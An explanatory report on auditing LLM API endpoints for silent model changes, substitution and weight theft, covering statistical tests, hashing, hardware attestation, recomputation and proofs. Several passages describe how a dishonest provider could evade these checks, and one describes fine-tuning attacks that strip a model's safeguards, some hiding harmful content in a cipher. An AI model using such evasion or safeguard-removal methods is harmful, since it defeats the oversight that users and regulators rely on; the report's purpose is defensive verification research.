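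The auditor sends the prompt, say, 10 times on Monday and 10 times on Friday, and averages each token's log probability on each day. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two averages for token *i*, and *m* is the number of different tokens that appeared, the test statistic is

*S* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

Suppose the average log probabilities of three tokens move from −0.70 to −0.60, from −1.20 to −1.35 and from −2.50 to −2.45. Then *S* = (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05)/3 = 0.10. Endpoints return only the few most likely tokens, so a token may be missing from some responses. The auditor then gives it the lowest log probability returned in that response, since its true value cannot be higher.

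Log probabilities fluctuate even at an unchanged endpoint, so the auditor needs to know whether an *S* of 0.10 is unusual. The auditor can check this with a permutation test, which doesn't require a trusted copy. The auditor pools the 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of 10 and recalculates *S*, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If nothing has changed, the Monday and Friday labels are interchangeable, so the real *S* should be similar to the shuffled values. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which *S* is at least as large as the real value. If 4 of the 1,000 shuffles reach 0.10, the *p*-value is 0.004.

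Longer prompts improve detection very little. The longest of the 16 prompts the researchers compared, at 33 tokens, improved the ROC AUC by only about 0.01 over "x". But a prompt of "x" is unlikely to trigger a filter for questions about biology or cybersecurity. The method would therefore probably have missed Anthropic's retraining of its biology filter, which changed the answers to many health questions. It could also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes the model stop writing sooner.

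### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Most endpoints on OpenRouter return no log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for these endpoints that uses only the visible tokens and is almost as sensitive as methods that use log probabilities.

For most prompts, one token's logit is well above the rest, so at a temperature close to zero, a tiny change in the weights doesn't change the answer. The researchers therefore look for border inputs, which are prompts on which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

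With two leading tokens whose logits differ by *g*, the probability of the higher one at temperature *T* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*/*T*)).

In a tie, *g* is zero and each token has a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose a light fine-tune raises one logit by 0.01 relative to the other. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the higher token becomes 50.2 per cent, and an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of answers to detect the change reliably. At a temperature of 0.001, that probability becomes 99.995 per cent, because dividing by the temperature magnifies the gap a thousandfold. A change to the weights almost never moves both logits by exactly the same amount, so almost any change breaks the tie.

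Rounding makes exact ties for the most likely next token fairly common, though they would almost never occur with unlimited numerical precision. Small variations in the server's arithmetic then determine which tied token the model outputs, so the same prompt gives different answers even at temperature zero. This variation makes individual answers hard to compare, but it helps the auditor find the ties.

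To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two answers are equally likely, three tries will produce both of them three times out of four. The auditor samples each border input 50 times as a reference, and later checks for changes by sampling five border inputs three times each. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input at 78 per cent of 131 endpoints, after trying up to 2,000 prompts at each. They could not test two endpoints on Amazon's service this way because those endpoints hide the model's reasoning, which contains its first tokens. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model, so the auditor has to search each endpoint separately.

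The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if any token appears in the reference sample but not in the new one, or the other way round. If *k* tokens tie and the samples have sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the chance of a false alarm at an unchanged endpoint is at most

*k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₁ + *k*(1 − 1/*k*)^*n*₂.

With two tied tokens and 50 reference samples, the first term is practically zero. The second is 2 × (1/2)^*n*₂, the chance that all the new samples show the same token.

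| New samples per prompt | False mismatch on one prompt | At least one false mismatch in five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 76% |
| 5 | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1% |

With three new samples, this rule would raise a false alarm at most checks. In practice the researchers use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the tokens' old and new shares, and average it over the five prompts. If the reference is split 50–50 and the new samples split two to one, the distance is 0.17. If all three new samples show the same token, it is 0.5. An unchanged endpoint with five exact ties would average 0.5 only if this happened on all five prompts, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 per cent. Averaging therefore makes three samples per prompt workable, although real ties are often less even.

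### How small a change the methods can detect

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of deliberately altered open models. They made 58 versions of each of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They trained some versions for 1 to 512 steps, using fine-tuning or LoRA with one example per step. The examples were real conversations between users and GPT-4, which resemble what a chat model already produces and so make the changes harder to detect. In other versions, the researchers set some of the weights to zero or added random noise.

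Log probability tracking was compared with Model Equality Testing and a small test of 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random whether a model had changed would give an ROC AUC of 0.5.

| Method | ROC AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Small MMLU test | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
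| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for log probability tracking and the MMLU test overlap, so there is only weak evidence that log probability tracking is more accurate overall. Their costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. These costs are for sampling each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so collecting ten new samples would take ten hours. They also depend on the provider accepting one-token requests. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not through its own API. Sixteen tokens an hour would still cost about $1.70 a year.

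The border-input study used nine models and a wider range of changes, so its scores are not directly comparable with those in the table. Border-input tracking reached an ROC AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and it scored 0.87 when the only change was a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues improved Model Equality Testing by running it at temperature zero, and it then reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

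All the methods had trouble with LoRA. The log probability study measured how far each kind of training moved the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model.

| Training steps | Distance with LoRA | Distance with ordinary fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's limited rank. An ordinary update to a block of weights is a sum of many independent patterns. If their sizes are *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on, the update's size is √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + …). LoRA at rank 8 can reproduce at most eight of these patterns, so even its closest approximation of the update is smaller.

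This can explain only part of the gap. The model's largest attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, have 896 rows and columns, so the eight largest patterns must account for at least √(8/896), or 9 per cent, of the size of the update. That limits the difference from this cause to about 11 times, far less than 3,000. LoRA also normally starts with zeros in one of its two strips, so its first steps barely change the model. The researchers also applied it only to the attention blocks.

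LoRA is easier to detect when the training is stronger. Zhu and colleagues' test detected it within one pass through 500 examples, but they used a learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, 100 times higher than TinyChange's. TinyChange therefore tests very light LoRA training, and a provider that wanted to change a model's behaviour noticeably would probably leave a larger trace. A change that leaves a small trace could still be harmful, because training on a few carefully chosen examples could alter how a model answers one dangerous question.

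### Suspected changes at commercial endpoints

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints run by 10 providers, for a combined 42.8 years of observation. They compared each 24-hour window with the one before and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

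An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The researchers set this high threshold to avoid false alarms, but it would exclude many of the small changes in TinyChange, so the true number of changes was probably higher. But two of the 37 appeared at both the free and the paid endpoints for the same model, so the 37 represent slightly fewer separate events. In another case, the displayed tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converts tokens into text.

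Fireworks had 9 suspected changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, while OpenAI had none in 6.9. If changes occur independently at a constant rate, OpenAI's result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 per endpoint-year, half the overall average. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were at endpoints serving open-weight models. Outsiders can run these models themselves, but a host can still change its own copy or software.

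The researchers asked four providers about some of the earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without the providers' confirmation, nobody can say how many of the 37 alarms reflected real changes, or how many involved the weights rather than only new hardware or software.

In the border-input study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found persistent changes at 8 of them. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. One alarm matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion weights. The company had disclosed this change, but the match confirmed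 that the method could detect a real change in ordinary use. Two other alarms, for a DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, came around the time Together AI replaced the same model, but the timing is only suggestive because these are different companies.

Eight changes in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study. The border-input study concentrated on cheap endpoints and used a different alarm rule, either of which could explain the difference. Its rule excluded any change that lasted less than four days, so the study could not detect a provider switching to a lighter model for a few busy hours.

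These studies look for changes over time, so they would not reveal an endpoint that was different from the start. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), which also monitored endpoints continuously, found large differences between providers offering a model under the same name.

### Subtle and partial substitution

The strongest criticism of outside testing comes from Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* They tried several methods on providers that substitute a similar model or make the substitution for only some requests. They concluded that no software method was both widely applicable and reliable against a provider determined to avoid detection.

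Researchers trained text classifiers to tell four models from their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy was between about 49 and 52 per cent, no better than guessing, although earlier researchers had reached about 98 per cent when using the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart. Asking the models to identify themselves was no more useful, because they usually gave only a family name and a developer, and a system prompt could make them give false ones.

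Benchmark scores hardly changed either. Llama 3 70B scored 88.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its 8-bit version scored 87.5. Scores typically varied by 1.6 to 2 points between runs, so an auditor could not attribute the difference to quantisation. Cai and colleagues also compared several commercial services with local copies of the same models, using greedy decoding on 100 prompts, and found that the outputs never matched exactly.

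Model Equality Testing also did much worse than in the original study. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20 per cent even when all the answers came from an 8-bit version. For larger models, it fell to about 5 per cent, the same as the false-positive rate, when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version. Zhu and colleagues report similarly poor results for 8-bit models, so an auditor should not expect a few hundred text answers to reveal mild quantisation.

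Log probabilities performed best in these comparisons and could reveal even quantisation, but many providers do not return them. Border-input tracking, a later method, can detect very small changes at most endpoints without log probabilities, as long as the change affects the whole endpoint and happens after the auditor has collected the reference. TinyChange includes no quantised models, so its scores for pruning, noise and fine-tuning are only indirect evidence of how well the method detects quantisation.

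Partial substitution is harder to detect. If a provider sends 10 per cent of requests to another model, a border-input check, which makes 15 requests, has a 79 per cent chance of reaching the substitute at least once. But a single unusual answer moves the average distance by less than 0.1, which would rarely trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. A tester could send many more requests, but would then be more likely to mistake legitimate differences in temperature, system prompts and other settings for substitution.

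In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted the thresholds for such differences in versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test. With 200 requests, these versions then had no power to detect 10 per cent substitution, whereas the paper's own test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. That test also needs a copy of the weights, so it doesn't help with closed models.

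Customers who buy access to a closed model through a reseller can use the developer's own endpoint as the reference. *KBF* (2026) describes a method for doing this that detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a method with a true rate of 17 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms.

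*AgentProv* (2026), which tests how models choose software tools, warns that a significant difference does not prove substitution or misconduct, because a provider's settings can also affect the result. Prompts that resemble ordinary use make it harder for a provider to recognise a test and treat it differently, but Zhu and colleagues had not tested their method against a provider that knew exactly how it worked. For stronger assurance, Cai and colleagues recommend hardware that can attest to which model is running, but this requires the provider's cooperation.

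## Verifying from inside: hashes, logs, hardware and recomputed answers

A cooperative provider can give an auditor much better evidence than a shift in the pattern of answers. The simplest such evidence is proof that the weight files on its servers are the approved ones.

### Hashing the weights and logging the configuration

After approving a model, the provider hashes each weight file with a standard function such as SHA-256, lists the hashes beside the model's name and date, and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the provider signed the list and that nobody has edited it since. Each time a server loads the model, it hashes the files again and does not start the model if a hash differs from the one on the list. A processor core that hashes 2 gigabytes a second would take about eight minutes to hash a trillion 8-bit weights, and a server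 can divide the work among many cores.

The list has to include more than the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a system for checking parts of a model's calculations, provides separate hashes for the quantised weights and the scaling data, the numbers that convert low-precision values back to their normal range. Changing only the scaling data would alter the answers but not the hash of the weights.

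System prompts and routing rules change too often for a single signed list, so the provider can keep them in an append-only log. Each entry records the change, the time, the person who approved it and the hash of the previous entry. If someone later alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one recorded in entry 41. The provider could still rewrite every entry from 40 onwards, so it should send the latest hash to an outside body every day. Edits can also bypass the log unless the servers reject any prompt or routing rule without an entry.

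A matching hash proves that the file is the same, but not that it produced the answers users received. A provider could load the approved model on one server and send most requests to another. Faults can also arise after the model is loaded. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that kept its system from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Hashing the weights would not have revealed the bug, because it was in the software that ran them.

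A log of requests and answers narrows this gap if the provider keeps one, but Amazon's Bedrock service does not record requests by default. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes logs as the level of proof available in production. Even a signed log is only the provider's own account, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*. Stronger methods use the hardware to authenticate the software, recompute some of the answers, or attach a mathematical proof to them.

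### Hardware that attests to its software

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer where a program runs in memory that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The chip can sign a report, called an attestation, that identifies the software running there.

Cai and colleagues describe how to build such an endpoint. The main processor starts a protected virtual machine and hashes the core of its operating system and its start-up settings. A small program among the start-up files then checks the disk. The processor opens an encrypted connection to the graphics chip, which has its own protected memory. The inference program, which runs the model, loads the weights and compares their hash with the expected one. It also creates a pair of keys that identify it to users.

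A user checks the chip maker's signature on the report and compares the reported hashes with those of the published software. The keys let the user confirm that the connection ends inside the protected machine, so the provider cannot intercept the traffic. The provider has to publish its inference program, because the user can learn nothing from a hash of unknown software. The weights can stay private, but then the user learns only that the same model name always goes with the same hash.

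Cai and colleagues measured the cost of this protection for Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

Providers charge by the token and serve many users at once, so the 3 per cent loss matters most to them. The largest models run across many chips that constantly exchange data, and a test on one chip doesn't show how much protecting those exchanges would reduce performance.

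A provider can also use attestation to prevent unapproved changes. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a scheme in which a security chip measures every stage of a server's start-up, and a separate key server releases decryption keys only if the measurements match an approved list. A server with altered software could not decrypt anything. The companies describe the scheme as an early sketch, according to noze. Anthropic says its two reasons for the work are to protect model weights and to protect user data. The scheme could reassure a sceptical outsider only if someone other than the provider controlled the list of approved measurements.

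Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip maker. The risks Song lists include theft of the maker's signing keys, faults in the chip's built-in software, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. Song adds that the protection depends on particular graphics chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. According to noze, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the scope of its H100 protection. This matters more for an audit than for ordinary cloud security, because the party under suspicion may own the building and have unlimited time alone with the chips.

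The attestation also covers only what runs inside the protected environment. If a filter or router runs outside it, the provider can change that filter or router without affecting the attestation. A useful attestation must therefore cover the filters, the system prompt and the routing software. Few outsiders could use one today. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that publishes enough to verify that the model in use is the one that was evaluated.

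### Recomputing saved answers

An auditor who has the weights can also use a trusted machine to recompute answers that the provider has already given. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the values that enter and leave each block of the calculation, and the customer recomputes some blocks inside a TEE. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the records. A numerical match, within a tolerance for rounding, shows that the calculation was correct.

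The tolerance is the hard part, because rounding can tip the balance between two nearly tied tokens. Token-DiFR, the main method in Karvonen and colleagues' study, measures how serious each disagreement is. The provider and the auditor share a seed, the number from which software generates its random draws. Most modern inference programs add random noise to each token's logit and choose the token with the highest total. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is the noise that the seed produces, then the total is

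*s*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ.

The auditor gives the prompt and the finished answer to a trusted copy of the model and calculates these totals at every position. Each token's score is the highest total at that position minus the total of the token the provider reported.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.0, the temperature is 1, and the noise added to them is 0.3 and 1.2. The totals are 2.3 and 2.2, so the auditor expects the first token. If the provider reported the second, the score is the gap between the totals, 0.1, which rounding might explain. If the second token's noise had been −0.8, its total would have been 0.2 and the score 2.1, which is much harder to explain by rounding. In the study, more than 98 per cent of tokens usually matched exactly and scored zero. The auditor limits the influence of extreme scores and averages over many tokens.

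To set the alarm threshold, the auditor first runs the approved system on trusted hardware, perhaps on several types of chip, and records how much the averages vary. Karvonen and colleagues did this for three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using hundreds of thousands of tokens from each configuration. They then introduced faults one at a time, including 4-bit quantisation of the weights, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and 8-bit storage of the cache, where a model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens. The ROC AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, was as follows:

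| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Wrong temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

These figures average over all possible thresholds, including some with far too many false alarms. The researchers also calculated the score for false-positive rates below 1 per cent only, on a scale where 0.5 still means guessing. By that measure, detection of 4-bit quantisation scored 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 only at 1,000 tokens. Detection of the wrong temperature was no better than guessing, even with 10,000 tokens, but an auditor using the same chips and software as the provider could detect that fault with a few thousand.

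Token-DiFR is much more sensitive than tests that compare only the general pattern of answers. It detects 8-bit quantisation within a few thousand tokens, whereas Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test mostly failed to. It is also harder to evade. The researchers adjusted the temperature of a quantised model so that its tokens were, on average, as probable as those of the original. A simpler test based on average probability then missed the quantisation, but Token-DiFR still detected it.

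The choice of honest systems for calibration affects which changes the test can detect. When the researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, a common inference program, the disagreements were about as large as those from the 8-bit cache. They left the Hugging Face results out of their main baseline. Including them would have raised the threshold and made the 8-bit cache harder to detect. The provider and auditor should agree before testing on which software counts as equivalent, because this is a matter of judgement.

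The checks take little compute because a model can process a finished answer three to five times faster than it can generate one. At a few dollars per million tokens, generating 10,000 tokens for a check costs a few cents. The provider only has to accept seeds and disclose how it samples tokens.

At temperature zero, the auditor doesn't need a seed. The researchers checked five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format and system prompt, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A dishonest host could pass this test by using the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero, so checks of ordinary traffic require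 seeds.

### Fingerprints of internal values

When two systems choose the same token, that token does little to distinguish them. A provider can supply more information by saving a fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers its layers calculate while producing each token. TOPLOC saves the positions and sizes of the 128 largest activations in the final layer and compresses them. According to *TOPLOC* (2025), this takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. Saving every activation in a layer with 4,096 16-bit values would take 8,192 bytes per token.

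TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its own tests, with no false positives. But Karvonen and colleagues report that its single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantisation. The threshold seems to be the problem, because TOPLOC's fingerprints revealed 4-bit quantisation within a few tokens once the researchers had calibrated a threshold for each model. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between them. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

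Neither fingerprint can show that the approved model wrote the text. A provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model, then run the approved model over the finished text and save genuine activations. That would remove much of the saving, though perhaps not all of it, since reading text takes less compute than generating it. Token-DiFR covers this case because it checks whether each token is the one the approved model would have produced with the given seed.

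*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical use of TOPLOC in training a reasoning model on computers whose owners the organisers had no reason to trust. Checking an answer with TOPLOC was up to 100 times faster than generating it. The checkers could test a random sample of the batches, and the owners had a reason to be honest on every batch because they were rewarded for valid work and penalised for invalid work.

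### Exact recomputation and random checks

An auditor who could reproduce an answer exactly would not need to set a tolerance. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that differences between graphics chips complicate this, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting a model's outputs exactly on four types of Nvidia chip, without changing the inference software. The auditor has to know the hardware, the software versions, the weights, how the provider divides the model among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size varies much during operation, so the provider would have to log it.

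Another approach is to make the calculation independent of the batch, which the inference programs vLLM and SGLang now allow. *LLM-42* reduces the overhead by making answers repeatable only for selected requests. It generates text normally, checks it with a repeatable calculation and goes back to correct any mismatch. But if only auditors asked for repeatable answers, the provider could easily recognise their requests.

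An auditor can recompute only a small share of real traffic. If 1 per cent of answers come from the wrong model, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The provider should send hashes of its answer log to an outside body before the auditor picks the sample. Otherwise it could regenerate the chosen answers with the approved model. The provider could also keep a false log from the start, so the auditor should include some answers that customers or undercover testers have saved, and check that they appear in the log.

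### Mathematical proofs of an answer

All these recomputation methods require someone other than the provider to have the weights, or to work on the provider's premises. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing, without revealing the weights, that they produced a given answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights as a hash does. For each answer, it then expresses the whole calculation as equations and generates a proof that they hold. The verifier checks the equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Anyone can run this check on an ordinary processor.

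The obstacle has been the time needed to produce a proof. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a calculation on just 16 tokens took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for Llama 2 7B. That paper's alternative commits to a record of the calculation in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only small random parts of it, so it gives less assurance about the rest.

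In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works with far larger models. The company tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Also in November 2026, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a system for longer texts and smaller models.

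| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights, 17 billion used per token | 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time on one graphics chip | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
| Size of that proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check it | 17 s on 24 processor threads | 19 s on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
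| Covers random sampling | No | Yes |

At 110 tokens per second, one chip can prove about 9,300 requests of 1,024 tokens a day, so a service with a million such requests a day would need about 108 chips just for proofs. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model with vLLM. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own version of the model, and a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. This overhead rules out proving every answer in most services but is low enough for random checks.

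Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights, so the system suits open models and auditors who are allowed to see the weights anyway.

A more basic limitation is that both systems prove the calculations of a whole-number version of the model, whereas providers normally use floating-point numbers, which involve rounding. The two versions often give different results. Sable's version chose the same most likely token as the ordinary model at 86 per cent of positions in a test text. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check. Solberg found that this version scored within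 1.7 points of the ordinary model on two benchmarks for the two Qwen3 models tested, so users might not lose much quality.

Song's system keeps the ordinary floating-point calculation and proves that randomly chosen parts of it were done correctly. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the calculation would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times the work. The system can expose a switch to a model that needs much less computation, but smaller changes can stay under the limit and go undetected.

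A proof also doesn't show when the calculation took place. As *Seal, Then Sample* points out, a provider could answer with ordinary software and later prove a separate run of the approved model. This is harmless if the proof covers the exact text the user received. The user also has to know that the commitment belongs to the model in the safety evaluation, and only a signed record can establish that.

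### Comparing two versions of the weights

Once a hash or a recomputed answer has shown that the weights changed, an auditor with both versions can study what kind of change it was. For each block of weights, the auditor subtracts the old numbers from the new ones, *D* = *W*new − *W*old, and calculates the relative size of the difference, ‖*D*‖ / ‖*W*old‖. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. If the old block has a size of 100 and the difference has a size of 0.5, the block has changed by 0.5 per cent. Comparing the results across blocks shows where the model changed.

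The pattern of the differences can suggest how someone changed the weights. After a LoRA update at rank 8, a standard decomposition of *D* gives at most eight sizeable components per block, while ordinary fine-tuning usually produces many more. After 4-bit quantisation, the weights in each small group take at most 16 different values, and the differences look like rounding errors.

The size of *D* is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. If someone reorders a model's internal units and rearranges their connections to match, *D* can be very large even though the model works exactly as before. A small, well-aimed fine-tune can change behaviour substantially while *D* stays small. The auditor therefore also has to run both versions to compare their behaviour.

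*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how to find out what a model was fine-tuned for. The researchers gave the original and fine-tuned models the same text, unrelated to the fine-tuning data, and subtracted one model's activations from the other's at the first few tokens. They then amplified the average difference and added it to the model's activations as it generated text. The output resembled the fine-tuning data in format and subject, even though the input was unrelated. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the subject of the training much better than agents that could only question the models.

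The method worked on models with 1 to 32 billion weights that researchers had trained for narrow purposes, such as stating a false claim as true. The traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. A provider's normal updates draw on broad data, so their traces would probably be harder to read. Someone who wanted to hide a fine-tune could also mix in ordinary text.

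*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) addresses the related problem of customers using a provider's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards. An AI agent receives the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. It reads the data, designs questions to draw out the suspected behaviour, compares the two models' answers and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless fine-tunes. The agent detected about half of the attacks, including some that hid harmful content in a cipher, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

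The paper concludes that the agent is not ready for production, since attackers would still often escape detection. The false-positive rate is also less certain than the number of audits suggests, because repeated audits of the same five harmless models show little about how the agent would judge a different one. An auditor could use the same approach on a provider's own updates only if the provider handed over the training data.

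### Choosing a method

The right combination depends on who holds the weights and whom the auditor is prepared to trust.

| Situation | Start with | Add | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative provider | Signed hashes and an append-only log | Token-DiFR on a random sample of answers | The provider could leave traffic out of its log |
| Distrusted provider | Recomputation by an outsider who holds the weights | Attestation, with inspection of the hardware | The outsider's copy of the weights could be stolen |
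| Regulator without staff on site | Attestation reports and daily log hashes | Proofs for randomly chosen requests | Physical attacks on the chips, and the limits of current proofs |

A cooperative provider can start with hashes and a log with little effort. Token-DiFR is worth adding even if nobody suspects dishonesty, because it also catches bugs that leave the files unchanged. The provider can run it on its own traffic without giving the weights to anyone.

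An auditor who doesn't trust the provider should choose which answers to check and recompute them on separate machines. Anyone can already do this for open models, but the provider of a closed model would have to give the weights to a secure third party or let auditors install their own equipment on its premises. If it refuses both, attestation is the next best option, preferably with seals or cameras that make the chips harder to tamper with.

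A regulator without staff on site can check attestation signatures and log hashes from its own office. It could also require the provider to commit to each day's answers, then pick a few hundred at random and demand proofs. Infobae reports that one use Anthropic proposes for FlashProve is helping regulators who allow only approved models. But FlashProve is an unmaintained research prototype, and Ticong reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to build it into its commercial Claude services. A regulator that needs results this year would have to rely on attestation and appoint an outside auditor to visit the data centre occasionally.

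## Finding copied weights

Copying a model's weights does not change the deployed system, so tests of that system cannot reveal the theft. Detecting it requires looking for the weights as they leave the provider's network or for the copy in use.

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole model and can run it without the provider's filters. Distillation instead trains another model on the first one's answers, which requires only customer accounts, not access to the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A distilled model has its own weights, so comparing weights will not reveal the distillation. The provider has to look for it in customer records, such as groups of accounts sending similar prompts in bulk.

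### Detecting a theft at the source

Weights are stored as files, so an investigator can start with the access logs, which list who or what read each file and when. A server normally reads the whole model when it starts, but a complete read by an engineer's laptop, or by a server that is already running, needs an explanation. Logs help less against a thief who has taken over a machine that is allowed to read the weights.

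Current defences would probably not stop the most capable attackers. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, but level 4 is needed to stop most operations by the leading state attackers. Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more against such attackers, and OpenAI said it has many layers of protection.

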